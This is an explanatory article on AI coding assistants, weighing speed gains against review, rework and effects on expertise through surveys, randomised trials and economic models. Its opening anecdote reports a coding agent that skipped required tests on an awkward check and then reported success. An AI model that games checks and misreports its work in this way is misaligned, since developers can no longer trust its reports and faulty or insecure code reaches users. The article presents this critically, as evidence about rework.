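# AI coding assistants: faster work, rework and expertise

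## What counts as a gain in productivity or in expertise

An AI coding assistant helps people write software using a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and code to produce more of the same. The simplest assistants complete the line a developer is typing. The most capable, coding agents, edit files, run the code and carry out a task over many steps. *A look back before we look forward* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 44% of developers in the site's annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Hardly anyone doubts that these tools write code fast. People disagree about how much of that speed remains once someone has checked the code, corrected it and kept it running, and about whether the tools supply skill or only do routine work.

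iximiuz Labs' *Grounded Take on Agentic Coding*, one developer's account of work from January 2026, shows why it is hard to settle what counts as a gain. The developer, who has more than 15 years' experience, wanted to add author profiles to an existing product of at least 100,000 lines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced the public profile page in a couple of prompts and about 30 minutes. The dashboard where authors edit their details also looked like routine work, but the agent's draft of some 2,000 lines was bad, although it ran. It missed about a fifth of the places that used an old data field, and it failed to check profile links for embedded scripts, which left a security hole. When a required check for duplicate names proved awkward, the agent skipped the relevant tests and reported success. The developer described every fault in a long prompt, but the agent properly fixed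 almost none of them. The developer then discarded the draft and had the agent redo the work one issue at a time under explicit instructions, which went well. The page and dashboard together took two full working days, and the developer estimates that they would have taken at least a week by hand.

If a week means five working days, the finished feature arrived about 2.5 times as fast, though the five days are a guess at how long the work would have taken without the agent. Measuring only the time to the first draft would show a far larger gain, and counting lines of code would include 2,000 the agent wrote that were later discarded. The developer supplied the judgement that made the result safe to use, such as spotting the security hole.

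### Where rework arises

Rework means correcting, rewriting or discarding existing code, and it can happen at almost any stage of a change. Most teams keep their code in a repository, a store that records every version, often on the website GitHub. A change usually starts as an issue, a written request to fix a fault or add a feature. A developer takes the issue, opens a branch (a separate version of the code that can be edited without disturbing anyone else) and saves progress as commits, which are sets of changes that each have a description and can be reversed. The developer then submits the finished work as a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the project. Colleagues review it, ask for modifications and eventually merge it into the main code, which the team packages from time to time as a numbered release for users. Developers then maintain the code, fixing and extending it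 for years, often without having written the original.

The dashboard draft failed before the developer had accepted any of it. A repository may keep no record of a draft discarded this early, so this kind of rework can be missed.

Code that works can still need more work before a project will accept it. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged as submitted. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation, many broke the project's formatting rules, and over half had brittle or hard-to-read code. The staff estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes where the code had passed the tests, while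 the original maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for the whole task. METR calls these times very rough, and the model is now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to how much rework agents cause today, but the review does show what kinds of work can remain after code passes its tests.

This work now piles up at review. The engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because senior developers happened to read code faster than juniors could write it. Agents write code faster than anyone can read it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored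 the survey, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in at least the first finding.

Faults that reviewers miss cause rework later. A team may undo a merged change (a revert) or rewrite the new lines within weeks. Researchers use "churn" for the share of new code that developers change or delete soon after writing it. Sometimes users find the fault first. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* quotes an engineer whose features, generated with Claude Code, twice crashed the company's product. The engineer blamed bugs that are hard to spot in code that looks reasonable, and the temptation to skip careful reading when everyone is trying to go faster. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with a survey in InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), which found that the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding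 and maintaining it. However, Undo, the company that commissioned the survey, sells tools for tracing the causes of faults.

### Three generations of tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of assistants, which differ in how much of this chain they affect.

The first AI coding assistants were autocomplete tools. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, and it suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. The developer still put together every change, so the tool sped up only the writing of code. Chatbots followed from late 2022, and developers typically copied code out of them by hand.

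From early 2025 agents worked beside the developer. The developer describes a task, and the agent navigates the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again, while the developer watches and approves the changes. Agents that work alone arrived within months. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one that a developer starts by assigning it an issue, as they would to a colleague. It works on a remote machine and returns a draft pull request. The distinction between the two kinds has since blurred, because products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that some agents now review code too.

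So a 2022 study of AI assistance covers autocomplete, and one from 2025 may cover any of the three. In 2026 all three are in use, with agents dominant. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly between May and July, and 68% daily. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) found that the same developers attributed on average about 47% of the previous month's code entirely to agents, 38% to themselves with some AI help and 27% to themselves alone. (The shares add up to more than 100% because people chose from ranges.) Senior developers were more likely than juniors to have agents write nearly all their code.

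In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 people in late April, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The share using agents at work was 59%, up from 31% a year before. That is far below the JetBrains figure. The few weeks between the two surveys probably don't explain the gap, but the surveys also reached different people and asked different questions.

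Estimates from public records are lower still. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for marks that agents leave in a project, such as a commit line naming the agent as co-author, and estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted an agent by 21 February 2026. Amplifying (2026), which keeps a daily index of coding agents, found such marks on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests at the start of December. These figures are shares of projects and pull requests, whereas the surveys count people, and both figures miss agent use that leaves no mark. Autocomplete leaves far fewer traces than agents do. A researcher who uses such traces to sort projects into "with AI" and "without AI" therefore counts projects with untraced AI use as "without AI".

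### Four claims in one sentence

"AI makes developers more productive" can mean several things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical study used about five. Among studies that set out to examine productivity, 71% of the results based on people's impressions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on direct measurement. The wording of the survey questions may explain part of the difference, because a developer who disagrees with the statement "my productivity is improved" could mean either that nothing changed or that things got worse.

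Four claims need separating here, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The most modest claim is that a task takes less time with an assistant. To support it, someone has to time comparable tasks with and without the assistant, from the start until the change is fit to merge. Timing only the first draft would have made the iximiuz dashboard look like a great success.

A larger claim is that developers produce more software of value. Time saved on a task may go into waiting for review, or into jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Any figure for uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity, should therefore be labelled as uplift in time or in value. A developer who uses an agent mainly for marginal jobs can have a huge uplift in time and a small one in value. Evidence for the larger claim would be more working releases and more people using them.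 Both can rise much less than coding activity does. Demirer and colleagues estimate that adopting all three generations of tools raises commits by 180% but releases by only 30%, and they found no rise in the total use of new apps.

Another claim is that the tool contributes expertise, meaning the knowledge and judgement to choose a sound solution and recognise a faulty one. Passing tests is weak evidence for this, because whoever wrote the tests had already decided what a correct solution must do. Better evidence would come from giving an agent a goal without a method and having the people responsible for the code judge what it chose. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) partly does this. METR asked project maintainers whether they would accept AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests, and they would have rejected many of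 them.

The developer at iximiuz Labs ran into the same distinction as a user. On a job involving Google's storage service, Claude Code gave up on one requirement as impossible, and ChatGPT agreed. The developer did not know the service and could not easily check the answer, but still suspected it was wrong. The next day Claude Code met the requirement by making a few minor changes to code it had just written. Claude Code could evidently write the code, but its judgement of what was feasible was wrong, and a less persistent user would have believed it.

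The last claim is that the user becomes more expert. Assisted performance can't establish this, because it mixes the person's ability with the tool's. The evidence would have to come from unaided skill, measured by comparing what users can later do without the assistant with what similar people who never had it can do. A narrower test measures code comprehension, or how well someone can explain, debug or extend a particular piece of code. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents felt very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Confidence is a poor substitute for a test score, but this result is a reason to run such tests.

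A coding assistant is often compared to a junior developer who is quick and cheap on routine, well-specified work but needs someone senior to set the task and catch the mistakes. If the comparison is right, the gains should be largest on routine tasks, and the assistant should need less supervision as it gains experience, as a junior developer does.

### Trials, intervals and comparisons over time

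People choose when to use an assistant, which biases simple comparisons. For instance, developers tend to take up a new tool during a busy spell, so their output would look high that month even if the tool had no effect. In a randomised trial, the researcher instead picks at random which people or tasks get the assistant. Busy spells and talent then affect both groups roughly equally, so any remaining difference comes from the assistant or from luck.

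A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. METR estimated its agent's success rate at 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 57%. If METR repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. With only 18 tasks, the data were consistent with both an agent that succeeds one time in five and one that succeeds more than half the time. Similarly, when the interval for a change in speed includes values above and below zero, the data are consistent with either a slowdown or a speed-up. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, so it would not show whether the 18 tasks were unlike ordinary work.

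Often nobody has run a trial, so researchers use a difference-in-differences comparison instead. Suppose developers who adopt an agent go from 10 pull requests a month to 16, while similar developers without one go from 10 to 13. The adopters would probably have made three of their six extra pull requests anyway, so the agent's estimated effect is the other three. This estimate is valid only if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the agent.

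A comparison group can reverse a study's conclusion. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their repositories. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the agents were probably not the cause, because the reviews of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity changed in the same way. The 669 developers' pull request descriptions grew by 77%, and Awan does link that change to the agents.

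The comparison group is the main weakness, because some of those 228 developers may have used AI without leaving a trace. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when hidden use was less likely. But anything else that changed during that year could then affect the estimate. As a check, they ran the same comparison on two coding tools unrelated to AI and found very small effects.

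## Models of when a faster draft saves work

An assistant saves time on a task if prompting it, reviewing its draft and repairing the faults take less time than doing the task by hand. Write T for the time by hand, p for prompting (including any wait for the draft) and r for review. Only some drafts need rework, so rework adds its cost, k, multiplied by the chance of needing it, q. On average, then, the assistant saves time when

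p + r + qk < T

Suppose a task takes 120 minutes by hand. With an assistant, prompting takes 10 minutes, review takes 25, and four drafts in ten need an hour of rework. The average is 10 + 25 + 0.4 × 60 = 59 minutes, about half the time by hand. Now suppose the assistant produces the draft just as quickly, but the code is harder to follow. Review takes 50 minutes, and six drafts in ten need rework, which takes 120 minutes because the developer has to start again. The average is then 10 + 50 + 0.6 × 120 = 132 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

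Rearranging the condition gives the rework rate at which the assistant breaks even, q = (T − p − r)/k. This rate is 50% in the second case. It is above 100% in the first, so the assistant would save time even if every draft needed rework, taking 95 minutes instead of 120. A fairly unreliable tool can therefore save time for a developer who can repair a bad draft in an hour, but not for one who has to throw bad drafts away.

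Review also limits the gain, however good the drafts are. In the second case, prompting and review take 60 minutes even if no draft needs rework, so the developer can work at most twice as fast as by hand.

OpenAI applied a formula of this kind in *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, most of them outside software. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes per task, by their own estimates, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred its work to a human's in only 39% of comparisons. If an expert reviews each attempt and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the overall speed-up is only 1.12 times. For the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the speed-up was 0.87 times, meaning that using it would have slowed the expert down. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages*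 that even a model that always won would have reached only about 3.6 times, because the 109 minutes of review would remain.

Both models are now old, and the calculation holds them to a strict standard, because it assumes the expert redoes every piece of work that a grader liked less than the human version. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing attempts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that share, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 2.2, so the result depends heavily on what counts as needing rework.

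### Who pays for review and for missed faults

So far the formula includes only one person's time. On most teams a colleague also reviews the change, whether or not AI wrote it. Suppose the review takes 20 minutes for a handwritten version and 50 for the AI-written one, because the AI-written one is longer and its author can explain less of it. In the 59-minute case above, the developer saves 61 minutes and the colleague loses 30, so the team saves 31. If the review of the AI-written version takes 90 minutes instead, the colleague loses 70 and the team loses 9. The developer, who usually decides whether to use the assistant, saves 61 minutes in both cases.

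Faults that nobody notices delay rework even longer, which makes the assistant look better in the meantime. So q is the chance that a draft is faulty and that someone spots the fault, and a developer can lower q by checking less. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who each have an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft as it is and finishes in six minutes.

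Lijo proposes reporting the time saved together with the extra faults that reach the finished work, and calculating how much time each fault would have to take up to cancel the saving. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more faults per hundred tasks, the break-even point is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes per fault, so the tool is worth using if a missed fault takes less than ten hours to deal with later. A misaligned button probably does, but a security hole like the one in the iximiuz dashboard could easily take longer.

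Lijo models how long a reviewer should check a draft, treating checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to find a fault. In the worked example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if the reviewer catches it and 600 minutes if the reviewer misses it. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows the true error rate keeps checking until the chance that a fault remains has fallen to 0.85%. A better AI therefore shortens the checking, by about 11.5 minutes for each tenfold fall in its error rate, but the finished work becomes no more reliable until the AI's error rate is below that threshold and its drafts no longer need checking.

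A reviewer who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner than a reviewer with accurate beliefs, but ends up 33.5 minutes worse off when later repairs are included. These figures depend on simple assumptions, such as at most one serious fault per draft. The rule for checking time fails under other assumptions about how quickly people find faults, but over-trust did not make the work slower or more reliable in any of Lijo's 12 comparisons.

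Lijo also tested the idea on an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs with nine figures each. When the reviewer was told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This is weak evidence about human reviewers, who may respond differently to the same information. People also seldom know the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no faults.

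Developers may check too little even when they judge the AI's reliability correctly, because much of the loss from a failure falls on someone else. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. In the settings used for the paper's plots, a human gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and each unit of the worker's effort counts as a loss of only 0.3 units to the employer. If doing the task by hand takes 3 units of effort and delegating it takes none, unchecked delegation saves the worker 3 units but loses them 1.4, because success is ten percentage points less likely. The employer gains 0.9 units from the saved effort and loses 2.6. Overall, the worker is 1.6 units better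 off and the employer 1.7 worse off.

The same AI can make another worker much more valuable. Someone who caught every AI error and redid those tasks by hand would succeed about 91% of the time, more often than either the AI or the human alone. Who gains in this model therefore depends on skill at checking, whereas before AI only skill at doing the work mattered. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating all similar tasks, so two developers of nearly equal ability may work in completely different ways, one doing them all by hand and the other delegating them all. Huang and colleagues find that a better AI can even lower the quality of some workers' output, because they delegate work that they used to do more carefully. An employer could respond by making developers answer for faults found later, but stronger incentives aren't guaranteed to help in every case in the model.

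### Cheap tasks and valuable tasks

Uplift in time and uplift in value differ because people change what they work on once AI makes some tasks faster. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster someone could now do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do their present work than they could have without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth with AI.

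METR's example is an engineer who works eight hours a day and needs an hour for each document and each pull request. Before AI, the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request and leaves documents unchanged. The engineer still splits the day equally between the two, so now completes four documents and eight pull requests.

- **Old tasks:** the original four and four would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%.
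- **New tasks:** the four documents and eight pull requests would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%.
- **Value:** suppose a day's work is worth the square root of documents times pull requests, so that more pull requests help less and less if documents don't keep pace. Value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, an uplift of about 41%.

The new list should be worth between a third and 50% more than the old one. With AI, the engineer could do a third more of everything on the old list, so whatever they choose instead should be worth at least that much. Before AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new list in eight hours but preferred four documents and four pull requests. Two-thirds of the new list is therefore worth no more than the old list, so the whole of it is worth at most 50% more. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the general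 result. Economists have long used the same argument to show that two common price indices lie on either side of the true cost of living.

The measures differ more when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes one hour, the three uplifts are 67%, 124% and 200%. A survey that asks developers how long their recent work would have taken without AI measures the third, which is the largest.

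The gap is largest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would previously have taken months, but the author had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much. Suppose an app is worth two hours of someone's time, would have taken 200 hours by hand and now takes one. The uplift in time is 200-fold, but the person is only one hour better off. With AI, tasks like this can fill a working week and add little value in total, even if each is worth the time it now takes.

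By this reasoning, METR thinks that Tamkin and McCrory (2025) probably overestimate how much the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy, which they put at about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly use Claude for kinds of task that account for about 11% of wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. But the 80% comes from requests that people chose to give to Claude. A translator may hand over only the paragraphs that Claude handles well and do the rest as before.

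The ordering also assumes that doubling every output doubles the total value, and that people know what is worth doing and how much AI helps with each task. These assumptions may fail in practice. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and so writes seven documents and only two pull requests. The uplift on old tasks is still 33%, because AI could have saved that time. The uplift on new tasks is only 12.5%, and the value of the day's work has fallen by about 6%. METR gives other reasons the ordering could reverse, such as people spending time on a tool now because they expect to be better at it later. There is also no standard way to divide work into tasks, so two researchers could get different uplifts from the same week of work.

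### Bottlenecks after the code is written

Code has to pass through review, testing and release before anyone can use it. How much extra code helps depends on how easily it can replace human effort at those stages, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is zero, code and human effort work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so more of one alone adds nothing. At higher values, more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other.

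A production function with constant elasticity puts this into numbers. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both equal to 1 before AI, and give them equal weight. With elasticity σ, output is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 in software development, so ρ is −3. If code triples and human effort stays the same, output is (½ × 3⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24, a rise of 24%. With unlimited code, the first term vanishes and output rises by only 26%. The table shows how the result changes with the elasticity.

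| Amount of code | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | +21% | +33% | +41% |
| Tripled | +24% | +50% | +73% |
| Ten times | +26% | +82% | +216% |
| Unlimited | +26% | +100% | no limit |

These numbers are only illustrative, since the equal weights are arbitrary and a real stage may rely far more on one input than on the other. But whatever the weights, if the elasticity is below 1, more code alone can raise output only up to a ceiling. In this example, at an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code produces most of the possible gain.

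Each additional stage shrinks the gain further. If the 24% gain passes through another stage of the same kind, about 10% remains. A modest improvement close to the release can therefore do more for the finished product than a huge one in code writing. In the illustration, combining the tripled code with a fifth more human effort at the next stage raises the gain from 24% to 48%, while unlimited code alone would raise it only to 26%.

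The assumption of fixed human effort is also the main weakness of this argument. Developers who spend less time writing can spend more time reviewing, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such adjustments to keep the model solvable. AI may also take over part of the review. In their model, AI output at each stage counts only to the extent that a person has reviewed it, and better AI reduces the review each unit needs. If the output of a stage needed no review, that stage would no longer be a bottleneck. But a team that stops reviewing before the AI is reliable enough has not removed the bottleneck, because it will have to deal with the missed faults later.

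### Routine labour or expertise

Review and repair require someone who can tell good code from bad, so an assistant's value also depends on what the developers working with it know. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explains why firms divide work by knowledge. It is difficult to find out in advance who can solve a given problem, so production workers learn to handle the common, easy problems and pass only the harder ones to specialists. Many software teams work this way, with juniors handling routine issues and bringing difficult ones to a senior developer.

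*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this hierarchy. Each person in the model can solve a share z of problems alone, and each request for help takes a fraction h of a specialist's time. A specialist can therefore support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers. If workers can solve 60% of problems and each request takes half of the specialist's time, one specialist can support five workers, who together bring two of their five problems to the specialist. If the specialist can solve 90% of problems, the team of six solves 4.5 problems. The same six people working separately would solve 3.9.

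In Ide and Talamàs's model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, and computing power is plentiful enough for firms to run a great many of them. Ide and Talamàs distinguish autonomous AI, which can carry out tasks as well as give advice, from AI that only advises. They give GitHub Copilot, in its original role as autocomplete, as an example of AI that only advises. Coding agents are much closer to autonomous AI.

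In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) ask what automation leaves for people to do. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and assume that each worker must be able to do every task that a machine can't. In their model, automating the easy tasks makes the remaining job harder, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. Pay falls if the hardest tasks are automated, because more people then qualify.

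Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. Accounting clerks mostly lost the easier part of their job, such as basic bookkeeping, which left them with more problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their job and kept tasks such as counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations.

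**If AI acts as routine labour**, Garicano's hierarchy implies that AI agents will handle the common problems and that specialists' time for the exceptions will become the scarce resource. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the best specialists switch to supervising AI agents, and the most able ordinary workers move up to solving problems for others. Those who stay in routine work compete with the agents and get help from weaker specialists than before. The most knowledgeable people gain, and people who know about as much as the AI lose. The least knowledgeable also lose, unless the AI is nearly as knowledgeable as the best routine workers. Autor and Thompson's model predicts that a developer's job would shrink to its harder parts, such as design, diagnosis and review, and that fewer people would do it for higher pay.

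Senior developers therefore do better in both models, but the models differ on what happens to other developers. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more useful work than people and agents can do together, so everyone keeps some kind of job. In Autor and Thompson's model, people without the remaining expertise have to leave the occupation. That model also assumes that cheaper output raises demand more than proportionally. If customers didn't want that much more software, automating the routine part could also reduce demand for developers, and pay might not rise.

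The hierarchy also works only if workers ask for help when they are stuck, which the agent that built the iximiuz dashboard failed to do. If the specialist in the example above had to check everything the agents produced, and each check took as long as answering a request for help, the specialist could support two agents instead of five. Even if the agents solved more problems, that number would rise only if checks became quicker or the agents could reliably tell which of their results needed checking.

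**If AI acts as an expert**, production workers in Garicano's hierarchy can take hard problems to the AI and need human specialists only for what it can't solve. In Ide and Talamàs's model, this pushes the weakest specialists back into routine work. The least knowledgeable people now gain because they get better help cheaply, and the most knowledgeable still gain because they can solve problems that the AI can't. People with knowledge close to the AI's level lose. If the AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable gain even more because it doesn't compete with them for tasks, but total output is lower. The finding in early studies that autocomplete helped novices most may therefore not hold for agents that do the task themselves.

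Experts fare worse in Autor and Thompson's model. If AI took over design and diagnosis, developers would be left with tasks such as describing what users want and trying out the result. Many more people could do that job, and it would pay less. In this model, expertise in an automated task has no market value, however long it took to acquire. The two models disagree less than they seem to, because the top specialists in Ide and Talamàs's model would also lose their advantage if AI could solve every problem.

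Ide and Talamàs point out that the same AI may count as basic in a country with many knowledgeable workers and as advanced in a country with few. The same reasoning applies to firms. A team of database specialists can use an agent as cheap labour for database work, while a two-person company with no database specialist relies on the same agent as its expert. The company gains more knowledge from the agent than the specialists do, but it is less able to recognise a faulty answer, so it must either spend longer on review or accept that more faults will reach its users.

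## Randomised experiments on speed and on the upkeep of the code

A randomised trial can test directly whether an assistant still saves time once review and repair are counted, but only if the researchers time those stages too. In the best-known early trials of set tasks, they stopped timing once the code passed its tests, before a colleague had reviewed it or a user had found a fault in it.

### Early trials of autocomplete

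The most quoted figure, a 55.8% reduction in the time taken to complete a programming task with GitHub Copilot, comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. The experiment took place in May and June 2022, just before GitHub released Copilot to the public. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy HTTP server, a small program that answers requests for web pages, in JavaScript, and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. Everyone could see the twelve automatic tests, and timing stopped when a submission passed them all. Thirty-five people in each group finished, in an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without.

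The task suited the tool because it was short and standard, and nobody had to fit the code into an existing project. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, with more for finishing faster. Peng and colleagues, most of whom worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, did not examine the quality of the code. Their figure includes time spent on any repairs needed to pass the tests, but not on later corrections. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated software, the figure nevertheless became the most repeated productivity number in the material reviewed, and every later study of a broader group of developers found a smaller gain.

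*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that Google ran in mid-2024 with a task closer to its engineers' daily work. The trial asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a message-logging service to ten existing files. Half could use three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its surroundings and wrote code from a plain-English request. The task again ended when all the tests passed. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and previous use of AI, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time by 21%, but the interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more.

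Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied ordinary work instead of a set task. In 2022 and 2023 Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest. Combining the three experiments, which included 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests each developer completed per week by 26.08%. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

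Many developers who were offered Copilot did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those who received the offer signed up in the first two weeks, and take-up reached 42.5% only after two reminders months later. Cui and colleagues therefore divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in take-up. If developers with access produced 10% more on average, but only 40% of them used Copilot, the estimated effect on a user would be 10/0.4 = 25%. This scaling magnifies the noise along with the effect. The separate estimates were gains of 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture had also begun an earlier experiment but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. That experiment gives a rough estimate of a 39% fall, with a very large standard error, and including it lowers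 the combined gain to 21%.

Counting pull requests can make rework look like output, because a pull request that repairs an earlier one counts as another completed task. Cui and colleagues had only indirect measures of quality, and these differed between the firms. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a change rose by about 10%. At Accenture, developers compiled their code far more often, but the success rate fell by 17%, which may mean they were accepting suggestions and then checking whether the code ran.

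Results from other early trials varied just as much. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises one at ANZ Bank, where developers with Copilot finished programming exercises 42% faster. It also summarises one at a multinational company, where activity records of 51 developers showed no statistically significant change. Less experienced developers gained most in the trials by Peng and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues, but Paradis and colleagues found no clear difference by seniority.

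These results are dated, since few developers in 2026 rely on autocomplete alone. They support the conclusion that early assistants helped many people produce working code sooner, but not the claim that a typical developer became 55% more productive.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR designed its first trial to avoid artificial tasks and flexible measures of output. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

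Each developer listed real issues to work on, broken up where possible into jobs of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. Because developers described the work before the coin flip, they could not look more productive by splitting one job into several pull requests.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported how long they worked before submitting a pull request and how long they then spent on changes that reviewers asked for. The measured time therefore included time spent correcting the code before it was merged, but not time spent fixing faults found later.

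The developers completed 246 tasks, and those with AI allowed took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they took by 24%. Economists and machine-learning researchers who read a description of the trial predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. If a task would have taken 100 minutes by hand and took 119 with AI, a developer who believed this would think that it would have taken about 149 minutes by hand.

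The developers forecast fairly well which tasks would be long and which short, both with AI (a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect) and without it (0.59). But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which is harder to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Developers can also underestimate the gain from AI. The freelancers in the trial by Peng and colleagues thought that Copilot had made them 35% faster, well below the measured gain. A developer's impression of the time saved is therefore poor evidence, even soon after the work.

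### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled developers' activities in 143 hours of screen recordings and, after removing unreliable recordings, analysed 74 tasks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for output and reviewed it, and they were also idle for somewhat longer. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. The tasks took longer overall, so the time added by these activities and idleness must have exceeded the time saved on writing code and searching.

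Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they received in Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve an issue, then undid all the changes and wrote the solution by hand.

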